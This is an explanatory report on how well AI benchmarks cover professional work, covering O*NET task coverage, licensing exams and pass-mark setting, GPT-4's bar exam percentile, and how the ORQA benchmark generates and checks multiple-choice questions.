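The number of items required to count a task as covered affects the result as much as the category does. GDPval's public set has five items per occupation. Under Mercor's rule, an O*NET task would count only if all five items tested it, unless items written for other occupations also matched it. Almost all of the 208 tasks would probably no longer count.

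A threshold of one item is good for finding work that nobody has tested, but one item gives little evidence of how well a model performs a duty. Five items are better but still few. If a model completes four of them, its true success rate could easily be 50% or 95%.

But more items don't necessarily mean broader coverage. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matched its test items to O*NET's intermediate work activities, which are more specific than O*NET's 41 broad activities but less specific than individual tasks. Its 145 items for regulatory affairs specialists covered only four of the occupation's 13 activities, and its 117 items for procurement clerks covered only one of ten. Reporting only the number of items per occupation would hide these gaps.

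### Counting working hours

Working hours seem the fairest measure, but O*NET doesn't record them, so Mercor uses estimates by Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. For 876 occupations, they multiplied how often workers do a task by how long it takes each time.

The task frequencies come from O*NET's survey, with "hourly or more" counted as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two, and "daily" as one. No public dataset gives the durations, so the researchers asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer on each occasion, then calculated durations that fit the resulting ranking and add up to a typical working day.

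Ranking tasks by how long they take doesn't determine the share of time spent on each. Suppose a clerk answers two enquiries and writes one report in an eight-hour day, and the report takes longer than a single enquiry. The enquiries could take half an hour each and the report seven hours, or the enquiries could take two and a half hours each and the report three. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined how much the possible time shares vary and collected data from workers in several occupations to check their estimates. The time shares are still much less certain than a count of tasks.

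Weighting tasks by time can change the estimate of how much of an occupation language models could help with. Under an earlier weighting method, they could help with 44% of massage therapists' tasks, including treatment plans and records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16% of the therapists' time. A benchmark could therefore test all the paperwork in this occupation and still leave out most of the therapists' working time.

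On Mercor's map, by contrast, the covered tasks are 5% of all tasks but take up about 10% of working hours, either because they take longer than other tasks or because more people do them. Total working hours include manual work that office benchmarks don't try to cover, such as driving trucks and cooking meals. If half of all working hours were manual, for example, and all the covered hours were in the other half, coverage of non-manual work would be 20%.

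### Benchmarks that the counts leave out

Mercor and the university researchers both excluded ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. Mercor requires items in which the system does the work instead of answering questions about it. The map therefore excludes the professional accounting exams that GPT-4 passed in 2023. It also excludes ORQA, even though ORQA covers 116 occupations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many fields with few agent benchmarks already have good tests of smaller, single-step tasks.

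*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns a much wider range of benchmarks, 452 in total, including MMLU and a bar exam, to O*NET's 41 work activities. It still finds none for 17 activities, all of them physical or managerial. The 24 it does cover are fewer than Patwardhan and colleagues found in GDPval alone, probably because it assigns whole benchmarks to activities, while the other researchers matched individual items, so a single unusual item could add an activity.

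Some of its assignments are generous. It lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including MMLU and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Adding such question sets makes the coverage map fuller, but an employer learns little more about the work from it. A separate map for professional knowledge would be clearer.

Mercor also leaves out saturated benchmarks, on which the leading models already score very high. This makes sense for a company deciding which test to build next, but the excluded benchmarks may be the most useful ones for an employer who wants to know what AI can already do. Mercor concedes that the rule may understate coverage of tasks that are easier for models. Measured coverage could also fall as AI improves, because a task can disappear from the map once models have learned to do it.

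### Duties missing from O*NET

All these percentages are based on the assumption that O*NET's list of tasks is complete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that TaskNet, a Stanford project, interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, or about 13 per occupation. If other occupations have similar gaps, benchmarks cover an even smaller share of professional work than Mercor's 5% suggests. The comparison is approximate because TaskNet may divide work into smaller tasks than O*NET does.

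O*NET also lists tasks that TaskNet lacks. TaskNet matched 75% of the tasks O*NET lists for these occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). Workers may no longer perform the other 25%, or the interviews may have missed them. A benchmark maker who relies on O*NET alone could therefore write items for outdated tasks and overlook current ones. An item for one of the 79 missing tasks might not raise measured coverage, because the judge would have no O*NET task to match it to.

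## Can the exams that professionals sit be reused?

Organisations that license professionals had to decide what a test of a job should contain long before AI companies did. A licence is legal permission to practise, which lawyers and nurses need. A certification is a voluntary credential, which many network engineers hold. Both usually require passing an exam with an answer key and a pass mark, so these exams look like a ready supply of test items for benchmarks.

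### From a survey to an exam

Exam makers start with a job analysis, a survey that asks practitioners what tasks they do and how important those tasks are. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the bar exam that new lawyers take in most US states, did one in 2019 to prepare a new version of the exam. NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force* describes a list of 179 tasks, compiled from sources including O*NET and refined by focus groups of lawyers. Respondents rated how often newly licensed lawyers do each task, from 0 (not applicable) to 4 (weekly), and how critical it is, from 0 to 3 (essential). The survey also covered 77 areas of knowledge, such as bankruptcy law, and 36 skills and traits. To keep the survey short enough to finish, NCBE gave each respondent one of four parts at random. It received 14,846 usable responses, 79% of them from more experienced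 lawyers who had worked with or supervised new ones.

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) surveys newly licensed nurses every three years. For its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), it sent 23,747 of them a list of 149 nursing activities and asked how often they performed each one and how much it mattered for patient safety. Only 16.5% returned answers it could analyse, but a follow-up survey of nurses who hadn't replied produced similar ratings.

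A panel of experts then turns the ratings into a plan of topics and weights. A task gets more weight if more people do it, if they do it more often and if they consider it more critical. NCBE describes a common guideline of excluding any task that fewer than half of entry-level practitioners perform. For example, few new lawyers manage a client trust account, so the panel would probably leave that task out, even though some lawyers do it all the time. The exam therefore covers the work that beginners across a profession have in common.

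Next, experts write questions to fit the plan, and the exam board tries them out. According to Schwartz (2025), who heads NCBE's work on test measurement, more than 2,000 people sat a full-length prototype of the new bar exam in October 2024. The prototype had 100 multiple-choice questions, three sets of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each about a single case, and three longer tasks, such as drafting a memo. The answers helped NCBE judge how difficult the questions were and how well they worked.

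### Setting the pass mark

The most widely used way to set a pass mark comes from the measurement specialist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of practitioners imagines candidates who only just deserve to pass. For each question, each panellist estimates the percentage of these borderline candidates who would answer correctly. Here is an invented example with three panellists and four questions:

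| Question | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% | 75% | 80% |

The averages add up to 2.8 correct answers out of four, so the pass mark is 70%. A candidate therefore needs at least three correct answers to pass.

Panellists often give their estimates twice and compare them in between. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) shows the estimates of 13 panellists for ten questions. In the first round, the strictest panellist's estimates implied a pass mark of 82% and the most lenient's 57%. In the second round, the range narrowed to between 63% and 79%, and the final mark was 73.8%. A different panel could easily have set a different mark. Cizek also cites a report for the National Academy of Education that called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly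 because panellists may be unable to keep a borderline candidate in mind.

For the new bar exam, 84 panellists met in May 2025. Schwartz reports that they described the borderline candidate as someone who knows the core legal concepts and can do basic research but might still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgement. They used Angoff's method for the multiple-choice questions. For the written tasks, they picked real answers that only just deserved to pass. Finally, they checked whether the resulting failure rate seemed reasonable.

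Each jurisdiction sets its own passing score for the NextGen UBE, and NCBE only recommends a range. Exam scores run from 500 to 750, according to NCBE (2025). NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists 610 for Iowa and 620 for Illinois, so an AI system that scored 615 would pass in Iowa and fail in Illinois.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* explains that the model took the essays (30% of the marks) and the performance test (20%) as well as the multiple-choice questions. For a while this was probably the best-known evidence that AI could do professional work.

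Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined which test-takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with. NCBE publishes no percentiles for the exam, but GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score matched a chart of people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it.

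Martínez calculated that the same score, 298 out of 400, would put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time candidates. Among people who passed, GPT-4 would be at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. The estimates for first-time candidates and those who passed assume that scores are normally distributed. The original researchers rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

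Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the researchers graded the essays. If the total of 298 is right, GPT-4 passed comfortably. One advantage of a pass mark over a percentile is that it doesn't depend on which group GPT-4 is compared with.

Newer models do much better than GPT-4, which scored 75% against a human average of 68%, according to Illinois Tech. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 multiple-choice bar questions correctly. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it had little reason to overstate their scores, and the makers of all three models have since released stronger ones.

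Results in finance and in other countries are similar. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave models 980 questions from mock exams for financial analysts, and six models passed all three levels. Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, trained a model that scored above the official pass mark in the exam's original format, which requires candidates to judge several statements together. Most of these exams are no longer of much use for comparing leading models.

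### Collections of many exams

A benchmark of many professions needs many exams. *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (Noever and Ciolino, 2023) collected practice questions for 1,149 certifications, from cloud computing to wine tasting. It counted a score above 70% as a pass, and GPT-3 passed 39%.

About 1,100 of the certifications have only 5,197 questions between them, or roughly five each. With five questions, a model needs four correct answers to pass. A model that gets 60% of such questions right would pass about a third of these exams by luck, and one that gets 80% right would fail about a quarter. For the other 49 certifications, Noever and Ciolino used synthetic questions instead of real practice exams.

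The questions can also differ a lot from the real exam. GPT-3.5 scored 100% on questions for a certificate in offensive security, but human candidates have to break into a set of computers within about a day. It also passed the sommelier test without having to taste any wine.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used official exams in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*. They collected 2,822 questions that the South Korean government had published from its most recent licensing exams. The questions cover 14 professional licences, including those for lawyers, accountants, customs brokers and pharmacists. The researchers also applied the official pass rules where they could, although some exams rely too heavily on images to reproduce fully.

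For most of the licences, a candidate needs an average of at least 60% and at least 40% in every subject. Someone who scores 95%, 90%, 85% and 35% in four subjects averages 76% but fails. This rule changed the ranking of the models. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, but passed only 10 of the 14 exams, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 77.7% and passed 12. A benchmark that reports only an average would not show that a model did badly in one subject.

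The leading models passed most of the medical exams but did badly in law. Those models are more than a year old, so today's would probably pass more of the 14 exams. Hong and colleagues also found large gaps between scores on their own questions and scores on a translated version of MMLU, especially in law. The right answer to a legal question depends on the country, so a benchmark maker would have to collect separate legal questions for every country it wants to cover.

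### The OECD's practical exams

Some vocational exams require candidates to do a piece of work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to use such exams in its AI and the Future of Skills project, which compares AI with human skills. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two exploratory studies that used 13 tasks from German and US exams for dental assistants, office management assistants, product designers, metalworkers, cosmetologists and nurses.

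In July 2022, the OECD asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI could do each task. No AI system attempted the tasks. The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%, depending on the task. A majority thought AI could do four of the tasks, a majority thought it couldn't do five others, and the experts were divided on the remaining four. They also differed in general optimism, with one averaging 30% confidence across all the tasks and another 73%.

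Many of the task descriptions left out details the experts needed. One asked for a 3D computer model without saying what the object was. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because the descriptions left out the difficult parts. For example, the experts were 35% confident about a briefly described manicure but only 19% confident about a chemical hair wave described in detail. The manicure may also be easier, so it's hard to tell how much the description mattered.

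In September 2022, the OECD asked the experts to rate the abilities that nine of the tasks require of both AI and people. They found the categories vague and the scale confusing. Some also said that a job analysis written for people may not suit AI, because it can use a general term such as "dexterity" where an engineer would need to know the exact movements.

ChatGPT came out two months later and soon made some of the ratings on language and reasoning obsolete. Giving a system the exam is usually better than asking experts how it would do, at least when the work can be done on a computer.

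Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD has since begun comparing indicators of AI's abilities with the requirements of each occupation instead, and that office and administrative jobs are the closest match. On ORQA's questions, however, models scored lowest on these jobs. This may be because a model can have the general abilities an office job needs without knowing the specific rules that ORQA tests.

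### What a pass means for a model

The main objection to using these exams is that exam boards validate them for people. An exam doesn't have to test everything a professional needs, because human candidates already have other abilities the job requires and the exam is only one of several safeguards. Nobody has to check whether a law graduate can remember a conversation from last week or notice that a document is missing from a file. The model that overlooked the law firm's recoverable costs knew the rules but failed at something similar.

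Other safeguards cover what the exam can't measure. Lawyers in NCBE's survey rated integrity among the most critical traits, but NCBE considers it very hard to test reliably. State authorities look into each applicant's character instead. People who pass the exam can start work, often under supervision. In NCSBN's survey, 97.9% of newly licensed nurses had received some formal orientation, and more than half had worked with an assigned mentor, for ten weeks on average.

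The pass mark also depends on how hard each question is for people. In the Angoff example above, question 1 is easy for people and question 3 is hard. A model could get question 3 right and question 1 wrong and have the same total as a borderline candidate. An employer might worry about a lawyer who didn't know something that 85% of barely qualified lawyers know, but couldn't tell this from the total.

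Martínez adds that the bar exam is closed-book for people, while a model has absorbed so much text in training that it can in effect take the exam "open-book". The exam's content is also general and doesn't follow the law of any particular state. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) notes that legal and medical texts are abundant on the web, but documents about running a nuclear reactor are scarce. An open model with 31 billion parameters got only 52% of the reactor questions right before the researchers adapted it. That model is much smaller than the ones that passed the bar exam, so scarce text is only part of the explanation for its low score.

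Some exams also include written work, and models have done less well there. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on India's multiple-choice legal exams. Across three written papers for advocates, however, all five graders gave it a total 9 to 50 marks lower than the human candidate's, though three of them preferred its paper on advocacy and ethics. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models also passed the multiple-choice stage of other legal exams, but specialists found their written submissions incomplete or procedurally deficient. A benchmark that copies only the multiple-choice part of an exam therefore tests models only on the part they do best.

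Even so, exams have two things that most new benchmarks lack. The first is an answer key that experts have checked and that candidates who narrowly fail have a strong reason to challenge if it contains a mistake. The second is a pass mark, which makes a score easier to interpret, whereas 80% on ORQA can't be compared with a qualified person's score. A fail is probably more informative than a pass, because a model that fails an accounting exam through not knowing the rules is unlikely to do the work well without looking them up.

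Benchmark makers can lose the first advantage by copying exams carelessly. The original KMMLU took its questions from a website where people had uploaded old exams. Hong and colleagues estimate that 7.66% of its test questions had faults, including some that gave away the answer. For KMMLU-Pro, they took the questions from government files and had people check the text.

The second advantage disappears when the exam board keeps its pass mark secret. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) notes that the CFA Institute, which runs the financial analysts' exams, doesn't disclose the percentage needed to pass. Researchers who report that a model "passed" therefore mean that it met a threshold they had to choose themselves.

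### Jobs without a usable exam

Many office jobs don't require a licence. In the United States, nobody needs one to work as an editor, a customer service representative or a data entry keyer. Voluntary certifications fill some of the gaps, but Noever and Ciolino's collection leans heavily towards computing. In KMMLU-Pro, 1,205 of the 2,822 questions (43%) are medical. A benchmark built only from exams would miss many of the middle-income office jobs that other benchmarks also cover poorly.

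Copyright is another obstacle. American exam boards generally own their questions and keep many of them secret so they can reuse them. Researchers therefore often use mock exams, which may be easier or harder than the real ones. South Korea publishes its exam papers, which makes a benchmark like KMMLU-Pro much easier to build.

Once an exam is public, it can enter a model's training data. Hong and colleagues use only the latest year's questions and plan to replace them annually. The new bar exam reduces this problem for a while, since NCBE (2026) reports that ten jurisdictions gave it for the first time in July 2026, while 44 still used the old one.

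Even when the questions are unavailable, a benchmark maker can learn from the job analyses behind them. NCBE's 179 tasks and NCSBN's 149 activities are more detailed than O*NET's lists, and the ratings come from people who do or supervise the work. Those ratings could help decide which duties should get the most test items. But the analyses describe only the work of beginners, and they can be out of date by the time an exam appears. The bar exam that candidates first took in 2026 is based on a survey from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

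## How is a question with one checkable answer written?

Many office jobs have no licensing exam to borrow questions from, so benchmark makers have to write their own. Exam boards use panels of experts to write questions, but for ORQA, Krishnan and colleagues had a program write them from documents that govern each occupation, such as safety guidance and licensing rules. Each answer key refers to a short passage in one of these documents.

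### From document to question

The program starts with a list of trusted publishers for each occupation. For registered nurses, the list includes nursing associations, state licensing boards and federal agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The program searches only these publishers' websites, because an open web search would return too many blogs and marketing pages.

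It also skips research papers, even when a government website hosts them. Krishnan and colleagues reason that professionals are accountable for following rules and standards, not the result of a single study. This makes sense for nurses and electricians, but less sense for physicists, whose working knowledge is mostly in research papers.

The program cuts each document into overlapping chunks of a few thousand characters. GPT-4o copies out passages of one to three sentences and notes the duty and occupation each one concerns. It then turns each passage into a question with six options. The correct answer must follow logically from the passage. The distractors, or wrong options, are supposed to come from the same document. The last two options are always "All of the above" and "None of the above".

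Each draft then goes through nine automatic checks, illustrated here with the veterinary question about anaesthetic gases. Its passage, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives a limit of 2 parts per million (ppm) over up to one hour for halogenated gases, which include halothane and isoflurane. The right-hand column shows invented drafts that the corresponding check should reject.

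| Check | Draft it should reject |
|---|---|
| 1. The passage entails the correct answer | The key is "2 ppm over eight hours" |
| 2. The question is complete and makes sense | "What should the concentration be?", with no gas named |
| 3. The distractors fit the field | One option is "Repaint the operating room" |
| 4. No option paraphrases another | One distractor is "2,000 parts per billion over 60 minutes" |
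| 5. Only one option is correct | One distractor is "2 ppm over 30 minutes", which the passage also supports |
| 6. Options have similar lengths and don't hint at a source | The key begins "According to OSHA" |
| 7. The question isn't too easy | Three small models all choose 2 ppm |
| 8. General knowledge can't rule out a distractor | One option is "Let the gas build up until staff feel dizzy" |
| 9. The key is as specific as the distractors | The key is "an appropriate level", while the distractors give numbers |

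Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, does most of the checking. A different company's model writes the questions, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A last step, which Krishnan and colleagues tuned to human annotators' judgements, filters out questions that aren't good enough.

When a draft fails a check, the program tries to repair it and then repeats that check. It apparently doesn't repeat the earlier checks, although a repair can introduce new flaws. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked three models to correct questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. Running all nine checks again after every repair would be safer.

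Finally, the program normally limits a single website to at most 30% of an occupation's questions. The limit rises to 40–50% for a federal regulator central to the occupation and falls to 15–20% for a publisher with a looser connection to it. The 480 questions come from 187 websites. Professional bodies and licensing boards supply 57% of the questions, and government agencies supply almost all the rest.

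These limits spread the questions across publishers but not across duties. OSHA and the CDC together supply 94 questions, a fifth of the total, and many of these probably concern health and safety rather than the occupation's main work. The veterinary question, for example, is about the air staff breathe, not treating animals. A benchmark maker could also limit the share of an occupation's questions that concern any one O*NET task.

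### What the checks miss

The published question is what a veterinarian should do about the concentration of halogenated gases while a large animal is under anaesthesia. The correct option is to monitor and control it so that it doesn't exceed 2 ppm over one hour. The distractors are to keep it below 3 ppm over four hours, 1 ppm over two hours, or 5 ppm over one hour. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose 1 ppm over two hours.

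The answer key marks that answer wrong, but a veterinarian who followed that answer would also meet the 2 ppm limit, because whenever the average over two hours is below 1 ppm, the average over each hour is below 2 ppm. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) advises exam writers to avoid overlapping options and to ask for a minimum or maximum value instead. This question could have asked for the highest concentration that the guidance recommends.

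The options also contain clues for people who don't know the answer. Two of the four, including the correct one, mention one hour. NBME calls this kind of clue convergence. Writers often create distractors by varying the correct answer, so the correct answer tends to have the most in common with the other options. Only the correct option begins with "Monitor and control", and it is about 1.7 times as long as the 5 ppm option. That difference in length passes the sixth check, which has a limit of a factor of two.

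A more serious problem is that the answer depends on whose recommendation the veterinarian follows. According to OSHA's *Anesthetic Gases* (1999), the 2 ppm figure is a 1977 recommendation by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute. An association of industrial hygienists recommends much higher averages, 50 ppm for halothane and 75 ppm for enflurane. OSHA itself has no specific limit for these gases, as its *Waste Anesthetic Gases* confirms.

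OSHA adds that NIOSH has no recommended limit for isoflurane, desflurane or sevoflurane, the most widely used anaesthetics when OSHA wrote the guidance. All three are halogenated. A veterinarian who uses isoflurane could therefore reasonably answer "None of the above".

The fifth check can't catch this because it compares the options only with the passage. The question should have named NIOSH, the year and the gas to tell the test-taker which rule to apply. Naming a source in the question doesn't give away the answer, though naming it in one option can.

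A passage of one to three sentences can also lose important qualifications. OSHA describes its guidance as advisory and stresses that it shouldn't prevent proper patient care. If a horse's heart stops during surgery, for example, the veterinarian should probably treat that before checking the gas reading. A model could give the 2 ppm figure correctly and still answer wrongly when something else matters more.

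### Rules for questions, options and keys

Exam writers have tried to avoid such problems for decades. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (2002), Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Balepur and colleagues used 19 rules from research on nursing exams to look for flaws in 12 AI benchmarks.

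Ten models tested on those benchmarks averaged 83% on questions that broke at most one rule and 75% on questions that broke two or more. Removing the second group moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, while removing the same number of questions at random moved it only to second. Flawed questions may also be harder for other reasons, so bad writing may not explain the whole difference. The model judges that looked for the flaws also made mistakes. The best single judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a judge that never reported a flaw.

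The stem, the part before the options, should ask one complete question. NBME suggests testing this by covering the options, because someone who knows the subject should usually be able to answer from the stem alone. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails this test because the reader can't tell what it is asking. Stems with "except" are risky because even someone who knows the subject may overlook the word. The stem should also give the country, date and authority when the answer depends on them.

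The options should be the same kind of thing, so that a test-taker can rank them on a single scale. They should be similar in grammar and length, and numerical options should be listed in order. Words like "usually" cause disputes because people interpret them differently, and words like "never" help guessers because absolute statements are seldom true.

Good distractors are mistakes that a partly informed person would make. Models often struggle to write them. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by models. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an atomic number changes. The marked answer is "zero", but the distractor "does not change" is also correct. Scores are lower on MMLU-Pro than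 on MMLU partly because models sometimes have to choose between two right answers.

The veterinary question could follow these rules better. Here is one possible version:

*During surgery on a horse, a veterinary team uses halothane. An air sample taken over one hour near the team averages 4 ppm. How does this compare with the maximum that NIOSH recommended in 1977?*

- A quarter of the maximum
- Half the maximum
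- Twice the maximum
- Four times the maximum

The correct answer is twice the maximum. The stem names the gas and the source, the options don't overlap, and someone who knows the limit can answer without seeing them. But the question still depends on remembering one number. NBME advises exam writers to test how people apply knowledge instead of whether they recall an isolated fact, and this version follows that advice only slightly.

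### "All of the above" and "None of the above"

ORQA's two fixed options, "all of the above" and "none of the above", go against most advice for exam writers. Nova Southeastern University's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice*, a list compiled from 46 textbooks, recommends avoiding both. The University of Texas at Austin's *Writing Multiple Choice Questions* recommends dropping "all of the above" to make guessing harder. A student who recognises two correct options can work out that the rest are correct too. The Texas guide accepts "none of the above" only when every option is completely right or completely wrong.

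Balepur and colleagues used 19 rules, including one against each of these options. In education, a question that breaks two or more of the rules counts as unacceptable, so every ORQA question would fail on its format alone. This standard is probably too strict. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that "none of the above" can be useful for testing whether a model will refuse to pick a wrong answer.

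"All of the above" also conflicts with ORQA's fifth check, which allows only one correct option. If "all of the above" were correct, the four options before it would be correct too. If the check is applied strictly, "all of the above" can never be the answer, and a guesser who noticed this would have a one-in-five chance instead of one in six. Krishnan and colleagues allow for questions whose correct answer is one of the fixed options, so the check may be looser in practice.

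Models find a multiple-choice question much harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models altered versions of MMLU questions. Scores changed little when "none of the above" replaced a distractor, but generally fell by 30–50% when it replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models in the test, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer and see that it isn't listed. Students have similar trouble, and their average fell from 61% to 42% in one study that Tam and colleagues cite.

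Those models are old, and newer ones may do better. Training can also change the result. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such questions, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was correct but lowered it from 64% to 55% when that option was a distractor. The model had partly learned to choose the option more often, and a benchmark maker wouldn't want scores to depend on that.

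If the fixed options in ORQA are mostly distractors, they probably do little harm, but they take the place of two better options. NBME recommends replacing "none of the above" with a specific statement. For a question about drug treatment for a newborn, it suggests an option saying that no drug is needed at this time. The veterinary question could include "NIOSH has no recommended limit for this gas", which would be correct for isoflurane.

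### Scores with and without help

Krishnan and colleagues ran 15 models on every question three times. In the main test, the models had the six options but no web search. In another, they had no options and wrote a short answer, and three model judges from different companies voted on whether it matched the answer key.

| Model | Six options | No options | Six options, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
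| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 50.6% | 50.4% |

Random guessing would score 16.7% with six options. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, got 33.3%. Each company's newer models generally did better than its older ones. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not among the 15 and would probably score higher.

Without the answer options, the three best models scored 6 to 9 points lower, and lucky guesses could explain nearly all of the difference. If Opus 4.6 knew the answers to 54.9% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would get a sixth of the rest right, which would add 7.5 points and bring its score to 62.4%. Its actual score without options was 53.1%, close to that 54.9%.

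This is a good sign for ORQA's distractors, because the options seem to help models little beyond letting them guess. The evidence isn't conclusive, since models don't guess completely at random and the judges can make mistakes.

Web search makes a bigger difference, raising the best models' scores to about 78–80% with answer options and 71–73% without them. Many of their closed-book errors are therefore failures to remember a detail available online. The score with search is more relevant for a model that will have web access, and most professionals would look up an exposure limit too. The closed-book score is more informative about situations where nobody thinks to check. For example, a model drafting a surgical schedule may never search for gas limits unless it already knows they exist.

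Even with web search, about a fifth of the model's answers are marked wrong. The model may have missed the right document or misread it, or the answer key may be wrong or depend on an unnamed source. These questions are a good place for human reviewers to start, because faulty keys are probably more common among them.

### Removing easy questions

The seventh check removes any question that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answer correctly. A question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better, so the filter makes the benchmark more useful for ranking. But it also distorts the ranking, because the three models used for filtering are among the 15 that Krishnan and colleagues tested.

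Suppose the three filter models all correctly answer the same 500 of 1,000 draft questions. The program removes those 500.

| | Each filter model | A stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among all 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |
| Correct among the 500 removed | 500 | 480 |
| Correct among the 500 kept | 200 (40%) | 320 (64%) |

The gap between the models grows from 10 points to 24, although neither model has changed. The filter models lose the most points because they answered all the removed questions correctly.

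In ORQA, Haiku 4.5 scored 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.0%. Both would probably have been closer to the leaders without the filter. The filter also affects which questions the models get right. The correlation between the correct answers of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is 0.94, but between GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5 it is only 0.07. Krishnan and colleagues warn readers about these correlations. A simple solution is to filter with models that won't appear on the leaderboard.

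The filter is likely to remove questions that every nurse and every model can answer, however important the facts they test. A score of 62.4% therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 can answer 62.4% of the questions professionals need to be able to answer. The program also tries to repair questions that are too easy, and the quickest way to make a question harder is often to ask about a more obscure detail.

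Despite the filter, the models answered 38% of the final questions correctly in at least 80% of runs, and another 40% correctly in no more than 20% of runs, which is close to chance. Only the remaining 22%, or about 106 questions, separate the models well. NBME considers a question uninformative if fewer than 30% or more than 95% of people answer it correctly, and treats such a result as a sign that the content may not suit the test-takers.

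A benchmark maker could keep the easy questions in a separate set that tests basic knowledge. Nearly all leading models might score 98% on it, which would make it useless for ranking them, but employers would still want to know about the 2% of questions that models get wrong.

### Checking the questions with people

Two annotators inspected a sample of questions while Krishnan and colleagues were developing the pipeline. They rejected some because the passage didn't support the answer marked correct, and others because that answer was too vague. Their judgement of whether a question was good matched the automatic judgement about 67% of the time.

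The 67% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the questions each side approved. If the annotators and the program each approved 80% of the questions at random, both would approve 64% and both would reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If each approved half, chance agreement would be 50%, and 67% would be some evidence that the automatic checks work.

Krishnan and colleagues report no scores from working professionals, who might do worse than the models on some questions. One question for flight attendants is about boarding pay under the labour contract at GoJet, a US regional airline, when passengers board a delayed flight, get off and board again. The answer matters to GoJet's crew, but an excellent flight attendant at another airline would have no reason to know it. A model with web search can find the contract, so the question mostly tests search ability.

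Finding more questions like this would take little of each professional's time. Most of the occupations have fewer than ten questions, so a person could answer those for their own job in about a quarter of an hour. Five people per occupation would be 580 people in total. They could also say whether someone in their job ought to know each answer. A question should be removed if they all get it wrong and consider it irrelevant, but it is probably worth keeping if they think they should have known the answer.

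### What one-answer questions can test

ORQA's method works best for rules, limits and procedures. One question is about the noise limit for workers in a meat-packing plant, and another covers what a toolmaker must check before moving the ram of a punch press in small steps. Mistakes on such points can injure people, so a model that advises workers should get them right. But the answer key shows only that an official source recommends something, and the source can be out of date. OSHA notes that the researcher whose 1974 study led to NIOSH's limit for nitrous oxide, another anaesthetic gas, later said he no longer believed his conclusions.

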